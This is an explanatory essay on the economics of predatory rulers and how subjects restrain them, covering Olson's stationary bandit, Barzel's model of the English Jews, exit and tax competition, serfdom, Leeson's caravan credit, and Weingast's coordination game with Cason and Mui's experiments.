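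Olson thought this was why subjects could sincerely wish their king a long life, and why so many societies let a king's son inherit, even though the son was hardly ever the most talented candidate. A king who expects his son to collect taxes after him has more reason not to seize his subjects' oxen. Even so, Olson found no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who consistently respected their subjects' property.

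*On the Ends of the State* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2021) uses the Congo data to examine what happens when a settled armed group loses its territory. By 2008 the FDLR, a Rwandan group formed partly by perpetrators of the 1994 genocide, controlled 18 of the surveyed villages. It had a reputation for brutality and few ties to the villagers. Yet it ran courts, seldom attacked the villages, and collected about $500 a year from each in poll taxes, six times what it got from them by pillaging. In 2009 some 30,000 Congolese and United Nations troops drove it into a nearby forest. The army couldn't guard every village at night, and the FDLR came back to rob the people it had been taxing. The chance that it pillaged one of these villages in a given year had been 9 percent, and it rose by 23 percentage points more than it did elsewhere.

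Henn and colleagues found little sign that the FDLR was punishing villagers for helping the army, or that it had become more violent elsewhere. But the military operation not only shortened the group's horizon, it also made taxation almost impossible, so the FDLR could only pillage or go without. The years before 2009 are better evidence for Olson's argument, because the group could have both taxed and pillaged, and mostly chose not to pillage. One former fighter told the researchers that "the bandit is only your friend if he gets something out of it".

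Driving out a stationary bandit can therefore leave his subjects worse off, at least until someone else can protect them. The published version of the study, *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* (2025), also examined cases where the Congolese state negotiated with rebels. Henn and colleagues found no increase in plunder in those cases, but the deals damaged the state's legitimacy and encouraged new rebel groups to form.

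A long and secure reign doesn't help subjects if the ruler wants something other than revenue. In Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), the economist Tyler Cowen objected that Olson treats the stationary bandit as something like a profit-maximiser, and cited Stalin and Mao as counterexamples. Olson could answer part of this objection. He thought most of the harm from autocracy came from rulers' appetite for armies, prestige and territory, and a ruler who wants tanks still needs a productive country to pay for them. But he has no good answer for a ruler who will accept a smaller harvest to break people he distrusts, or who fears that richer subjects could overthrow him.

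### Producers the ruler can replace

A ruler's stake in what subjects produce protects particular people only while the ruler would lose income without them. Barzel (1992), in *Confiscation by the Ruler*, used this idea to explain why English kings protected Jewish moneylenders for over a century and then ruined them.

The Church forbade Christians to charge each other interest, but Jews could lend to Christians. The Crown barred Jews from almost every other trade with Christians, and they were entirely at the king's mercy. He could seize their borrowers' bonds at any time. But as a Christian he could not collect interest, so he would have had to call in the loans, and he would have lost the tax he took from the lenders each year.

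In Barzel's model, the king does not confiscate the Jewish lenders' capital as long as his tax on each pound lent is at least what he could earn by seizing that pound and using it himself. A common interest rate was 43 percent a year. Suppose the lenders needed £13 of every £43 they collected to stay in business, so the king could take £30 a year on each £100 lent. If his own projects would earn £20 on the same £100, he does better by taxing, and his promise not to confiscate is self-enforcing. Now suppose rival lenders arrive and offer loans at 30 percent. The Jewish lenders have to match that rate, which leaves at most £17 to tax, so the king does better by confiscating.

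The history fits fairly well. By one estimate, Jews paid the Crown about £3,000 a year in the later twelfth century, perhaps a seventh of its revenue. Kings helped Jewish lenders collect what they were owed, and from the 1190s required them to register their loans, which made the loans easier to enforce and to tax. A Jew who converted to Christianity could no longer charge interest, and the king confiscated his property. Italian lenders began operating in England in 1223 and were prominent by the middle of the century. In 1239 Henry III demanded a third of the Jews' movable goods, and over the next two decades he took much of what they had. Edward I expelled the impoverished community in 1290.

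Barzel called his evidence "rather spotty". He could not test his prediction that the king would confiscate when he had better uses for the money, because nobody knows what return the king could earn. He also could not explain why the Italians felt safe from the same king. The Crown doesn't seem to have taxed their loans, so letting them in meant giving up revenue that, under Barzel's theory, it should have protected. Barzel himself mentioned the hostility to Jews that surrounded the expulsion, and this may explain more of what happened than his model allows. The order of events still supports his main point, since the heavy confiscation began once borrowers could borrow elsewhere.

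The king still had an encompassing interest in England after 1239, and the ruin of the Jews did not conflict with it. A ruler who wants a productive country can sacrifice any group if others will do its work. A ruler whose income comes from oil wells or machines may be able to sacrifice nearly everyone.

### What the subjects keep

Olson disliked the phrase "predatory state" because a settled ruler behaves less like a wolf among elk than like a rancher, who guards and waters his cattle so that he can sell them. The theory predicts that rulers will protect production, but not how much of the gain will reach the producers.

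Subjects may gain nothing from having a ruler. Skaperdas (2011), in *Proprietary Public Finance*, pointed out that McGuire and Olson assume the ruler keeps to the tax rate he announces. In Skaperdas's model nobody trusts him to, so producers divide their time between growing crops and guarding them from the ruler, just as they would from bandits. Under anarchy, half the population turns to banditry, and producers and bandits end up with 0.25 units of output each. A ruler then hires a fifth of the population as guards and eliminates banditry. Total output rises by 60 percent, but the ruler takes the whole increase and everyone else still has 0.25. If he is better at extracting crops than the bandits were, producers spend even more of their time guarding and end up with about 0.15, less than they had under anarchy.

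In the Congo study, Sánchez de la Sierra measured villagers' welfare by their cattle purchases, the number of weddings, and how many people moved to the village. Welfare was about a quarter of a standard deviation higher when a militia from the area controlled the village, and about a third of a standard deviation higher when Congolese soldiers did. Groups that represented foreign interests brought no detectable gain, although they taxed just as readily. Because armed groups might choose villages that are already doing well, he also examined what happened after a 2003 peace agreement made many of them withdraw, and again found a gain, but only from militias.

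He attributed the difference to the groups' purposes, since militias and the army at least had a mission to look after the population. That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fit his data neatly. The gain came from regional militias, which villagers in one province regarded as legitimate only about a fifth of the time. Villagers trusted their own self-defence militias far more, but these brought no clear benefit, and he suggests that they were too weak to protect anyone. In any case, the foreign groups show that a ruler can settle in a place and tax people without making them better off.

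Even a ruler who keeps his word leaves subjects only what keeps them productive. How much that is depends on how strongly they respond to the tax. To vary the response, let the fraction of output that survives the tax be (1 − t)^e. With e = 1 this is the case worked out above. A higher e means that people cut back more sharply when the ruler takes more. His best rate is 1/(1 + e), which gives the following results for a potential output of 100:

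| How strongly subjects respond (e) | Tax rate | Output | Ruler takes | Subjects keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 75% | 63 | 47 | 16 |
| 1 | 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 | 20% | 41 | 8 | 33 |

The ruler's greed and security are the same in every row. People who have to keep working no matter how much he takes are left with the least, even though they produce the most. He has no stake in people too old or ill to produce anything he can tax. Subjects do better when they can credibly threaten to produce less, or to take their work and wealth elsewhere, if he asks for too much.

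## Leaving and withholding

Subjects who can't fight a ruler may still be able to move themselves or their wealth out of his reach. Economists call this exit. Suppose a farmer produces 100 a year, and a neighbouring lord with empty land would take him on and tax him 10. Moving would cost the farmer the equivalent of 15 a year. His present lord can therefore take up to 25, and above that the farmer does better by leaving.

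Charles Tiebout built a theory of local government on people's freedom to move in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956). He wanted to know how a local government could find out what its residents were willing to pay for, since anyone who expects to use a park regardless has reason to pretend he doesn't care about it. Tiebout argued that people show what they want by choosing where to live. Families who value good schools move to a town with good schools and high taxes, and a town that charges for things nobody wants loses residents. He assumed that people know what every town offers, have many to choose from, and needn't worry about finding work because they live on dividends, conditions that few people living under a king could meet.

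Exit restrains a ruler only if it takes away something he wants to keep. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Albert Hirschman compared exit with voice, by which he meant any attempt to change things from within, such as a petition, a protest or a vote. He described Nigeria's state railway, which stayed bad even though lorries competed for its freight. The customers who minded most about delays switched to lorries, so the railway lost the people most likely to complain. Its managers hardly noticed the lost revenue, because the treasury covered its losses. Hirschman also noted that rulers in Latin America had long encouraged their critics to go into exile.

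### Competition between governments

In *The Power to Tax*, Brennan and Buchanan applied Tiebout's idea to governments that want as much revenue as they can get. They argued that dividing taxing powers among regions can partly replace a constitutional limit on taxes, because people and capital move away from regions that tax heavily. They predicted that governments would take less of a country's income in total if regions did more of the taxing and spending.

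They also saw that regional governments would be tempted to stop competing and agree on high taxes. Each region would then gain by undercutting the others, so the agreement would tend to break down. *Interstate Tax Competition*, a 1990 article in the Cato Journal, argues that such a cartel seldom lasts unless a higher government can coerce the members.

Weingast's 1995 article set out the conditions under which competition between regions would protect markets. He called the arrangement market-preserving federalism:

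- Each level of government has its own defined area of authority.
- The central government can't take back the regions' authority whenever it likes.
- Regional governments have the main responsibility for regulating the economy within their borders.
- Goods, people and capital can cross those borders freely.
- Regions pay for their own mistakes, without bailouts or unlimited credit.

The condition on the central government is the hardest to meet. A centre strong enough to keep regional borders open may also be strong enough to take over the regions, which is the original dilemma again. But it might have reasons not to. In *A Political Economy Theory of Partial Decentralization*, Hatfield and Padró i Miquel consider voters who own little capital and would like to tax it. Investors who expect a high central tax invest little, so these voters may do better by leaving some public services to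 local governments that are afraid to tax capital.

In *Federalism as a Commitment to Preserving Market Incentives* (1997), Yingyi Qian and Weingast used this theory to explain China's growth after 1978. Investors needed to believe that the state would neither rob successful firms nor rescue failing ones, and no Chinese court could hold the Communist Party to either promise. But the central government had let local governments run much of the economy and keep a large part of the extra revenue they raised. Officials who robbed local firms would lose investment to other places, and townships had trouble keeping loss-making factories open because they couldn't print money.

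China only partly met Weingast's conditions. Provinces often blocked one another's goods, and in 1994 the central government took back a large share of tax revenue. The economists Olivier Blanchard and Andrei Shleifer later argued that local officials promoted growth largely because the Party could reward or dismiss them. If so, much of their restraint came from the Party's power over them, and competition alone might not have produced it.

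### Whether competition restrains governments

Wallace Oates tested Brennan and Buchanan's prediction in *Searching for Leviathan* (1985), using data on 43 countries and the 48 mainland American states. He found no reliable tendency for decentralised governments to take a smaller share of income. Later results were mixed. Jeffrey Zax found in 1989 that American counties with more centralised local government had larger public sectors. In 2003, Jonathan Rodden found that decentralisation went with slower growth of government where regions raised their own taxes, and with faster growth where they relied on central grants. Rodden's result fits Brennan and Buchanan's theory, because a region that spends other people's taxes has little to lose when its own taxpayers leave.

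The size of government is a poor measure of predation, though. As Oates recognised, people may want a local government to do more because they find it easier to control. Treisman (2002) used a more direct measure, perceived corruption, and found that it was higher in countries with smaller local jurisdictions, where competition for capital should have been fiercer.

Competition for capital may fail to discipline governments because some have no chance of winning. Most earlier models assumed that all regions start out alike. *Does Competition for Capital Discipline Governments?* (Cai and Treisman 2005) lets them differ in endowments, such as minerals, location or an educated population. In its model, each government divides its budget between infrastructure, which includes anything costly that makes investment more productive, and other spending, which may go to public services or to officials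 themselves.

In their model, output is F = A·k^α·I^β, where A stands for endowments, k for capital and I for infrastructure. If capital can't move, a government builds until another unit of infrastructure is no longer worth its cost. If capital can move, building also attracts investors, so every government has a reason to build more. But capital also flows towards regions with better endowments, and infrastructure is worth less in a region that has lost capital. Once capital has settled, a well-endowed region has (A₁/A₂)^(1/(1 − α − β)) times as much capital as a poorly endowed one, where A₁ and A₂ are their respective endowments.

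The table shows how infrastructure changes when capital becomes free to move, for α = β = 1/3, equal numbers of the two kinds of region, and the same initial capital in each.

| Endowment of the better regions, relative to the others | Poorer regions' share of capital | Infrastructure in poorer regions | Infrastructure in better regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | +84% | +84% |
| 1.5 times | 23% | +24% | +128% |
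| 2 times | 11% | −13% | +145% |
| 3 times | 4% | −51% | +155% |

With these numbers, once the gap in endowments passes about 1.8 to 1, governments in the poorer regions build less when investors can move their capital freely than when they can't.

Cai and Treisman compared this with Russia, where private capital could move fairly freely among 89 regions after 1991. Regions that started with better endowments later spent a larger share of their budgets on transport, communications and market institutions. The correlation was 0.48, or 0.27 without Moscow and St Petersburg. Samara, an industrial region, competed hard for investors and attracted them, while remote Tyva and Kalmykia let their infrastructure deteriorate and lost their residents' savings to other places. Cai and Treisman rightly call this evidence only suggestive, because well-placed regions might have built more even if capital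 had not moved. Their model also counts parks and graft as the same kind of spending, so a government that stops trying to attract investors hasn't necessarily turned to predation.

Regions can also compete in ways that undermine the central government. *State corroding federalism* (Cai and Treisman, 2004) gives examples from Russia, China and the United States of regional politicians who apparently attracted firms by helping them evade central taxes or regulations.

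Even where competition works, it mainly helps those who can move. Wildasin (2000), in *Factor Mobility and Fiscal Policy in the EU*, argues that competition for mobile capital and workers limits how much European governments can redistribute. A tax on capital may also fall on people who stay. Investors in a small open economy won't accept less than they could earn abroad, so the tax comes out of what workers or landowners receive. Lockwood and Makris (2004), in *Tax Incidence, Majority Voting and Capital Market Integration*, show that this shift can even lead voters to choose a higher tax on capital, and note that the evidence doesn't confirm the usual view that mobility lowers the tax.

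### Movable wealth and a say in policy

The threat of exit can make a ruler listen. In *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, Bates and Lien (1985) argued that a government in need of revenue may let taxpayers influence its policy so that they will pay more willingly. Taxpayers who can move their assets more easily may get a better bargain.

Suppose a king collects a yearly tax of 20 percent on a merchant's goods, worth 100, and on a landowner's estate, worth 200. He is considering a war that would be worth 30 to the landowner and cost the merchant 10. If he fights, the merchant will ship 60 of his goods abroad, and the king will lose 12 a year in tax. If he keeps the peace, the landowner may complain, but the king will still collect 40 from his estate. The king therefore keeps the peace unless the war would bring him some other gain. The merchant gets his way even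 though he has half the landowner's wealth and less at stake.

Bates and Lien were thinking of the rise of parliaments in western Europe. Cox, Dincecco and Onorato (2021), in *War, Trade, and the Roots of Representative Governance*, tested a related account with records of 145 Italian towns from 1000 to 1599. Towns were more likely to gain self-government if they were well placed for trade and had recently had a war nearby. Across 37 European monarchies, kings added townsmen to their councils of nobles only after some towns had begun to govern themselves. Cox and colleagues' main explanation is that kings who needed money for war sold rights to merchants who could pay. The fear that merchants would leave was one of several things that could lower the price of those rights. The results fit Bates and Lien's theory, but they would look much the same if merchants had gained their rights simply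 because they were rich.

England is a difficult case for the theory. Boucoyannis (2015) argues in *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation* that the English Parliament grew out of the Crown's strength. Adjusted for inflation, King John raised more than six times as much money between 1199 and 1216 as his predecessor had over thirty years. The barons who forced Magna Carta on him in 1215 held land, which they couldn't move. Later kings compelled nobles to attend Parliament and ordered towns and counties to send representatives with power to bind the people at home. Between 1258 and 1286, these representatives attended only six of fifty parliaments. In France and Castile, by contrast, kings were too weak to tax the nobility or bind the localities, and representative institutions withered.

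Boucoyannis's account better explains why Parliament became powerful, since nobles who couldn't escape a tax had good reason to control it. Bates and Lien's theory may still help explain what merchants could get from a king. Cox and colleagues accept part of Boucoyannis's argument, agreeing that parliaments were unlikely to arise where monarchs were too weak. The barons' success shows that people with no exit can restrain a ruler if enough of them are strong and act together.

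### Closing the exits

A ruler who loses by letting people leave has a reason to stop them. Return to the farmer who can move to a neighbouring lord for a tax of 10, at a cost of 15. Now suppose the lords agree to return one another's runaways. If they catch the farmer, he goes back to paying his old tax and has still lost the 15. Writing p for the chance that they catch him, the most his lord can take without making flight worthwhile is:

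10 + 15/(1 − p)

The lord can take 25 if no runaways are returned, 40 if half are, and 85 if four in five are. At 85, the farmer's need to keep enough to live on probably limits the lord more than the threat of leaving does.

Evsey Domar used similar logic in *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970) to argue that a farming society can have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work, but never all three. If good land is free, a peasant can earn as much on his own plot as he could produce for a landowner. The landowner has to pay him that much, which leaves the landowner nothing to live on. Landowners who want an income without working must therefore stop peasants from leaving.

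In the sixteenth century, Russia conquered large areas to the south and east, and peasants moved there from the centre. Because peasants could leave for this empty land, their lords had a strong reason to stop them. The government had granted estates to cavalrymen in return for military service, but an estate without peasants couldn't support a cavalryman. Great landowners were also luring peasants away from smaller ones. From the 1580s the government suspended the peasants' right to leave, and a law code of 1649 let owners reclaim runaways however long ago they had fled.

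Domar knew this couldn't be the whole story. The Black Death left England with plenty of land and few workers, yet serfdom declined even though Parliament tried to hold down wages and keep labourers in place. Lords must cooperate to stop workers from leaving, but each lord who is short of workers gains by hiring another's runaways. Where enforcement is strong enough, abundant land may do workers little good. Austin (2009), in *Factor markets in Nieboer conditions pre-colonial West-Africa, c. 1500-c. 1900*, found that plentiful land in West Africa discouraged free hiring, and that the main market was in slaves.

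Modern states have milder ways to discourage departure. Britain, for example, has charged some people and companies that move abroad an "exit tax" on their accumulated gains. *Contribution to the study of "exit tax" in the UK* describes the tax as partly a means of influencing their behaviour.

### Paying for goods that don't yet exist

In the second half of the nineteenth century, many villagers in the interior of west central Africa could neither outfight the traders who visited them nor run away. The traders controlled the supply of guns. They brought cloth, gin and tobacco inland from the Angolan coast, usually in caravans of 70 or 80 people, to exchange for ivory, beeswax and rubber. Refusing to trade with a caravan that had robbed them would not have protected the villagers, because the caravan could just rob them again.

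Leeson (2007), in *Trading with Bandits*, explained how the two sides managed to trade. In his model, villagers first choose how much to keep in store, and the caravan then decides whether to rob them, trade with them or stay at home. He ranks the outcomes without giving figures, so these are invented:

| What the village has in store | Caravan's gain from robbing | From trading on the spot | From staying at home |
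|---|---|---|---|
| A lot | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Only what villagers need | 10 | 5 | 20 |

If the village stores a lot, the caravan robs it. The villagers foresee this and store only what they need, so the caravan stays home. Nobody gets robbed, but both sides lose the gains from trade.

Credit lets the traders and villagers trade while the village's stores stay low. The caravan hands over cloth, gin and tobacco now, and the villagers promise rubber that is still in the forest. When the caravan returns to collect, it gets goods worth 30. At a discount factor of δ, these are worth 30δ to the traders today, which beats staying at home if δ is more than 20/30, or about 0.67. Robbing the village would bring only 10. The traders can't easily take back what they handed over, because by then the villagers have drunk the gin and smoked the tobacco. Thompson later adapted this model to a superintelligent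 AI.

The villagers must also have a reason to keep their promise. In Leeson's model they keep it because the caravan will otherwise take what little they have. One trader, Hassani, seized ten men and ten goats from a chief who couldn't pay his debt. But the model leaves out the work that villagers would save by defaulting. If gathering the rubber were worse for them than losing what the caravan could take, they would do better to default, unless they wanted credit again.

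A trader who has paid in advance also gains a stake in the villagers, much like Olson's stationary bandit. He needs them healthy enough to hunt elephants, and he loses money if another caravan robs them first.

Leeson relied on the reports of about 20 European travellers. Henrique Augusto Dias de Carvalho wrote that traders in the region had to give credit if they wanted any success, and Paul Pogge reported that they waited months or years for repayment. Accounts of traders lending to villagers become common only after about 1850, when ivory, rubber and wax were replacing slaves as the main exports. The theory predicts this timing, because villagers could withhold rubber by leaving it in the forest but had no similar way to avoid being taken as slaves. The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because most of Leeson's travellers came in the later period, and traders might have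 paid in advance anyway for goods that took months to collect.

Slave raiding shows how much the mechanism depends on what the strong want. Whatley and Gillezeau estimate that between 1701 and 1850 slavers took about 10 million people from the coasts of West and West Central Africa, a region that had some 28 million inhabitants in 1700.

Villages that kept livestock or slaves faced a similar danger on a smaller scale. Suppose a caravan could get 25 by robbing such a village. Lending is then better than robbing only for traders whose discount factor is above 25/30, or about 0.83, and less patient traders attack. Leeson argues that these villages recovered some of what impatient traders stole by charging patient ones a tribute for permission to trade. A trader with a discount factor of 0.95 values the trade at 28.5, which is 3.5 more than he could get by robbing the village, so he would pay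 a tribute of up to 3.5.

Withholding works only if the strong party can't force people to produce. The caravans Leeson describes moved on, and supervising villagers in a forest would have been very expensive for them. In the neighbouring Congo Free State, King Leopold II of Belgium had soldiers and permanent posts. The British consul Roger Casement reported in 1904 that the state's agents held women hostage until the men of their villages brought in enough rubber. Villagers could no longer protect themselves by leaving the rubber in the forest.

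Withholding also requires villagers to act together. Suppose traders would gain 27 by lending to a village and 10 by robbing it, and each household that keeps a surplus adds 4 to what robbers could take. The traders still lend if four households keep a surplus, since robbery would bring only 26, but a fifth raises that to 30 and the traders attack everyone. Each household gets the full benefit of its surplus but bears only part of the danger it creates. Leeson avoids this problem by treating the village as a single player. Chiefs may have made that fairly realistic, since they often controlled whether outsiders could trade with their people.

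Withholding also does not guarantee good terms. Leeson acknowledges that a caravan with no competitors could pay villagers barely more than they would get by producing only for themselves. Villagers could get much better terms where several caravans competed. The traveller Verney Lovett Cameron complained that people who already had plenty of cloth would sell him nothing, or asked more than he could afford.

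## How subjects coordinate against a ruler who breaks the rules

A king whose army can crush a revolt in one county may be unable to put down revolts in forty counties at once. If he expected that many to revolt whenever he seized somebody's land, he would probably leave the land alone. But a man who revolts without his neighbours is likely to be hanged, so people want to know what others will do before they join. Economists call this a coordination problem, because resistance is worthwhile for each person only if enough others resist too.

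The ruler can make coordination harder by robbing a few subjects at a time. The rest have lost nothing yet, and he can buy their support with a share of what he took.

### A ruler and two groups

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, used a game to study when officials will respect citizens' rights. A ruler faces two groups of subjects, A and B, and can rob neither, one or both. The groups then decide at the same time whether to resist. Resistance succeeds only if both groups take part, and a group that resists loses 1 unit of payoff even if the resistance fails.

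The payoffs below come from *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012), which uses a version of Weingast's game. Each cell shows what the ruler, group A and group B receive, in that order. When the ruler robs a group, it loses 6 but he gains only 3, because the robbery destroys half the value. If he robs only one group, he gives 1 of his 3 to the other.

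| Ruler's choice | Neither resists | Only A resists | Only B resists | Both resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robs nobody | 6, 8, 8 | 6, 7, 8 | 6, 8, 7 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Robs A, pays B | 8, 2, 9 | 8, 1, 9 | 8, 2, 8 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Robs B, pays A | 8, 9, 2 | 8, 8, 2 | 8, 9, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Robs both | 12, 2, 2 | 12, 1, 2 | 12, 2, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |

If the ruler robs both groups, the outcome depends on what they expect of each other. A group that expects the other to resist gets 7 by resisting and 2 by submitting, so it resists. A group that expects the other to submit gets 1 by resisting and 2 by submitting, so it submits.

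Robbing only A is safer for the ruler. B gets 9 if it submits and at most 8 if it resists, so it submits whatever A does. A foresees this and submits as well.

So if they play only once, the ruler always robs somebody. Leaving aside random choices, the game has three equilibria, meaning combinations of choices in which nobody would gain by changing only their own choice. In these, the ruler robs both groups, only A, or only B. The three parties' total payoff would be highest if he robbed nobody, but he would then get only 6, instead of the 8 he can get by robbing one group.

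Weingast's way out depends on playing the game repeatedly. Suppose each group resists every robbery, including one it would profit from, as long as the other group has always done the same. If either group ever lets a robbery pass, they stop defending each other, and the ruler robs both from then on. When he robs A and offers B a share, B compares:

- resisting: 7 + 8δ/(1 − δ)
- taking the share: 9 + 2δ/(1 − δ)

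B does at least as well by resisting as by taking the share if its discount factor, δ, is 1/4 or more. At δ = 0.5, resisting is worth 15 to B and taking the share is worth 11. B expects to be the next victim if it doesn't help A, so it has a reason to resist even if it cares nothing for A.

The same groups could also end up with a ruler who robs A every year. If B always accepts its share of what the ruler takes and A never expects B's help, neither group gains by changing its behaviour on its own. Patience makes mutual defence possible, but each group must still expect the other to take part.

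Subjects also have to agree on what counts as robbery. If one group regards a new salt tax as theft while another regards it as ordinary government, the ruler can impose it without facing joint resistance. Weingast thought groups with different interests would find it hard to settle this on their own. In his theory, a constitution or a pact between leaders helps by stating publicly which acts call for joint resistance. If a constitution forbids taxes without Parliament's consent, a farmer in Kent can expect a merchant in York to recognise the same violation. Weingast applied the theory to England in 1688, when rival parties joined in deposing James II.

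Coordination among subjects partly answers the objection that a constitution needs an enforcer, because the subjects enforce it themselves. But this only works if the limit on the ruler is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on.

The ruler's own officials may also coordinate against him. He can't arrest a thousand people himself, and a policeman runs less risk in refusing an illegal order if he expects his colleagues to refuse it too. Dragu and Polborn (2013) argued that publicising human rights law can therefore restrain a government by changing what its administrators expect one another to do.

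Coordination can also make a ruler's threats less believable. A ruler can easily punish one lord who won't pay a tax, but punishing fifty may cost more than the tax would raise. The lords still need him to be strong enough to punish any of them who breaks the peace. *Elite Collective Agency and the State* (Ertürk 2019) suggests that elites can keep this protection and still limit the ruler if they act together, complying with the threats that serve them and defying the rest.

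### Why merchants needed guilds

A medieval merchant could hardly overthrow the ruler of a foreign port, but he could refuse to return. In *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994) asked why this threat wasn't enough to protect him and why merchants formed guilds.

Suppose x merchants bring a port trade worth £(2,000x − 10x²) a year. Trade peaks at £100,000 with 100 merchants, since additional merchants would get in one another's way and reduce it. After his costs, the ruler keeps 5 percent of the trade as tax. If he robs a merchant, he gets 30 percent of the value of the merchant's goods. At a discount factor of 0.9, losing £1 a year from next year onwards is equivalent to losing £9 today.

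| Merchants trading | Goods each brings | Ruler's gain from robbing one | His loss if only the victim stays away | His loss if everyone stays away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | £1,750 | £525 | £680 | £19,700 |
| 50 | £1,500 | £450 | £455 | £33,750 |
| 75 | £1,250 | £375 | £230 | £42,200 |
| 100 | £1,000 | £300 | £5 | £45,000 |

With up to 50 merchants, the ruler leaves each one alone because he wants that merchant's future taxes. With 100, the port is so busy that if a merchant he has wronged stays away, others take over nearly all of that merchant's business and the ruler loses very little. If four friends join the boycott, he still loses only about £113. Greif and his co-authors proved that when there are very many small merchants, separate boycotts can never protect them all at the most profitable level of trade, however patient the ruler is.

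A boycott by all 100 merchants would cost the ruler £45,000, more than the £30,000 he could get by robbing every one of them. But the boycott is hard to sustain. Once most merchants have left, each one who returns is valuable again, so the ruler can credibly promise to treat him well. Up to 50 could return safely. If 50 do, the boycott costs the ruler only £11,250, less than the £15,000 he could get by robbing the other 50. Merchants therefore need an organisation that can punish members who break the boycott. Barzel uses the term "collective-action mechanism" for an arrangement that lets subjects act together against their protector.

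The ruler also gains from such an organisation. Without it, he can credibly promise safety to only 50 merchants. It lets him attract all 100 and tax another £25,000 of trade a year, so he has reason to help merchants organise against any attempt he makes to rob them.

The best evidence comes from German merchants in Bruges, whom Avner Greif described in *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State* (2006). The city repeatedly violated the privileges it had granted them in 1252. In 1280 most of the foreign merchants in Bruges moved their trade to Aardenburg, and two years later the city offered new terms. It honoured these for the well-organised Italians and Spaniards but went on mistreating the Germans. Greif argues that this was because the Germans' local office, the Kontor, had no authority over merchants back in Germany, who could have broken a boycott by coming to trade.

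The German towns then learned to discipline one another. In 1284 they cut off food exports to Norway after Norwegians plundered a German ship, and posted ships in the Danish Straits to stop smugglers. When Bremen refused to take part, the other towns expelled its merchants from every Kontor. Norway suffered a famine and made amends. Between 1307 and 1309 the Germans boycotted Bruges without help from other foreigners, and this time the city kept the agreement for decades.

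Another embargo followed in 1358, after Bruges refused to compensate the Germans for losses in the war between England and France. The German towns, by now a league known as the Hansa, threatened anyone who broke the embargo with permanent exclusion. Bruges offered special privileges to Cologne, a member of the league, but Cologne turned them down. Bruges came to terms in 1360.

In the 1280s, Bruges treated organised and unorganised merchants differently, just as the theory predicts. Other cases fit the theory less well. Around 1050, the Maghribi traders, a group of Jewish merchants, apparently had no formal guild, yet they made the ruler of Sicily withdraw an extra tariff by taking their goods to Tunisia for a year. Greif replies that merchants could rarely make such a move permanent, because a trading centre was useful only if merchants from other regions came too.

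Genoa had a strong organisation but couldn't protect its merchants in Tabriz, in Persia. After the ruler confiscated their goods in 1340, Genoa banned trade with the city. It took the ban seriously enough that when a sick merchant travelled home through Tabriz, his father had to justify the journey to the board of overseas trade. The embargo led the ruler to promise compensation and good treatment in 1344, and the Genoese returned. Many of them were then robbed or killed, with losses of 200,000 lire. Evidently the prospect of another embargo was not enough to make the ruler keep his promise.

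### Guilds as cartels

The economic historian Sheilagh Ogilvie has argued that merchant guilds were mainly cartels, groups of sellers who keep competitors out so that they can charge more. In *Social Capital and Collusion* (2004), Roberta Dessí and Ogilvie challenged the view that guilds benefited trade as a whole because they helped rulers commit to protecting foreigners. In their account, a ruler grants merchants a monopoly in return for a share of the profits, at the expense of customers and outsiders.

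Greif finds it hard to see why powerful rulers would have helped foreigners form cartels, but a share of the profits would have given rulers a reason. His better argument is that a cartel should reduce trade, whereas trade often grew after merchants gained the right to organise. For instance, Catalan trade with Sicily expanded within months after the merchants gained privileges and a consul there in 1286. They gained both at once, so it is hard to tell which helped trade.

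Genoa's trade with North Africa more than doubled after a 1161 treaty that promised Genoese merchants security and cut customs duties only slightly. This suggests that merchants cared a great deal about safety. Greif himself explains that the treaty held because Genoa and the North African ruler were political allies, so the case doesn't show that the threat of an embargo kept merchants safe.

Guilds often had a monopoly of retail trade in their home towns, which fits both Ogilvie's theory and Greif's. Ogilvie would see the monopoly as the guild's purpose. For Greif, it gave members something to lose if they broke an embargo. Under Flemish rules of 1240, a merchant who ignored a guild's ban could not trade or lodge with the others. *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade* (Harbord and von der Fehr, 2011) questions whether guilds needed such punishments at all. In its model,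 a guild must be able to restrict its membership, but it can sustain an embargo without policing its members.

Subjects who can act together against a ruler can also do so against weaker subjects. A guild could well have protected its members from rulers while exploiting everyone else. Greif accepts that the Hansa, once secure, crushed rival merchants whether or not those rivals were more efficient.

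### Weingast's game in the laboratory

We can rarely tell from historical cases what people expected of one another, but an experimenter can control what participants know. Cason and Mui ran their version of Weingast's game with 522 people at universities in Australia and the United States, including 144 from an earlier study. One player in each group of three was the ruler, though the instructions used neutral labels. The groups played about 50 rounds for money.

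Some players met new partners every round, while others kept the same ones for longer. In half the designs, the two subjects could also send each other a private message after the ruler's choice to say whether they intended to resist, but they didn't have to follow through. The table shows how often rulers robbed at least one subject in the rounds after the first 20.

| How long partners stayed together | No messages | Private messages |
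|---|---|---|
| One round | 93% | 75% |
| A random number of rounds, eight on average | 88% | 53% |
| Eight rounds | 80% | 60% |
| All 50 rounds | 67% | 44% |

Rulers soon learned to divide their subjects. In the first ten rounds, subjects defeated 69 percent of attempts to rob both of them. After that, about 95 percent of robberies had only one victim.

Robbery never happens in the equilibrium Weingast described, but without messages, rulers in the experiment robbed someone at least two-thirds of the time, even when partners stayed together. Cason and Mui traced part of the gap to the fact that rulers, too, can remember who did what, which Weingast had left out. In one design, there were nine cases where the ruler began by robbing one subject and only the favoured subject resisted. In eight of them, the ruler robbed the favoured subject next, so a subject who refuses a bribe may lose the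 bribe and be robbed as well.

Messages helped mainly by revealing what the favoured subject would do. Subjects defeated the robbery 48 to 70 percent of the time when both had indicated that they would resist, but less than 4 percent of the time when the favoured subject had not. Messages reduced robbery even among players who met for only one round, where a purely selfish player would never turn down a bribe, so some players were apparently willing to give up money to stop a stranger being robbed.

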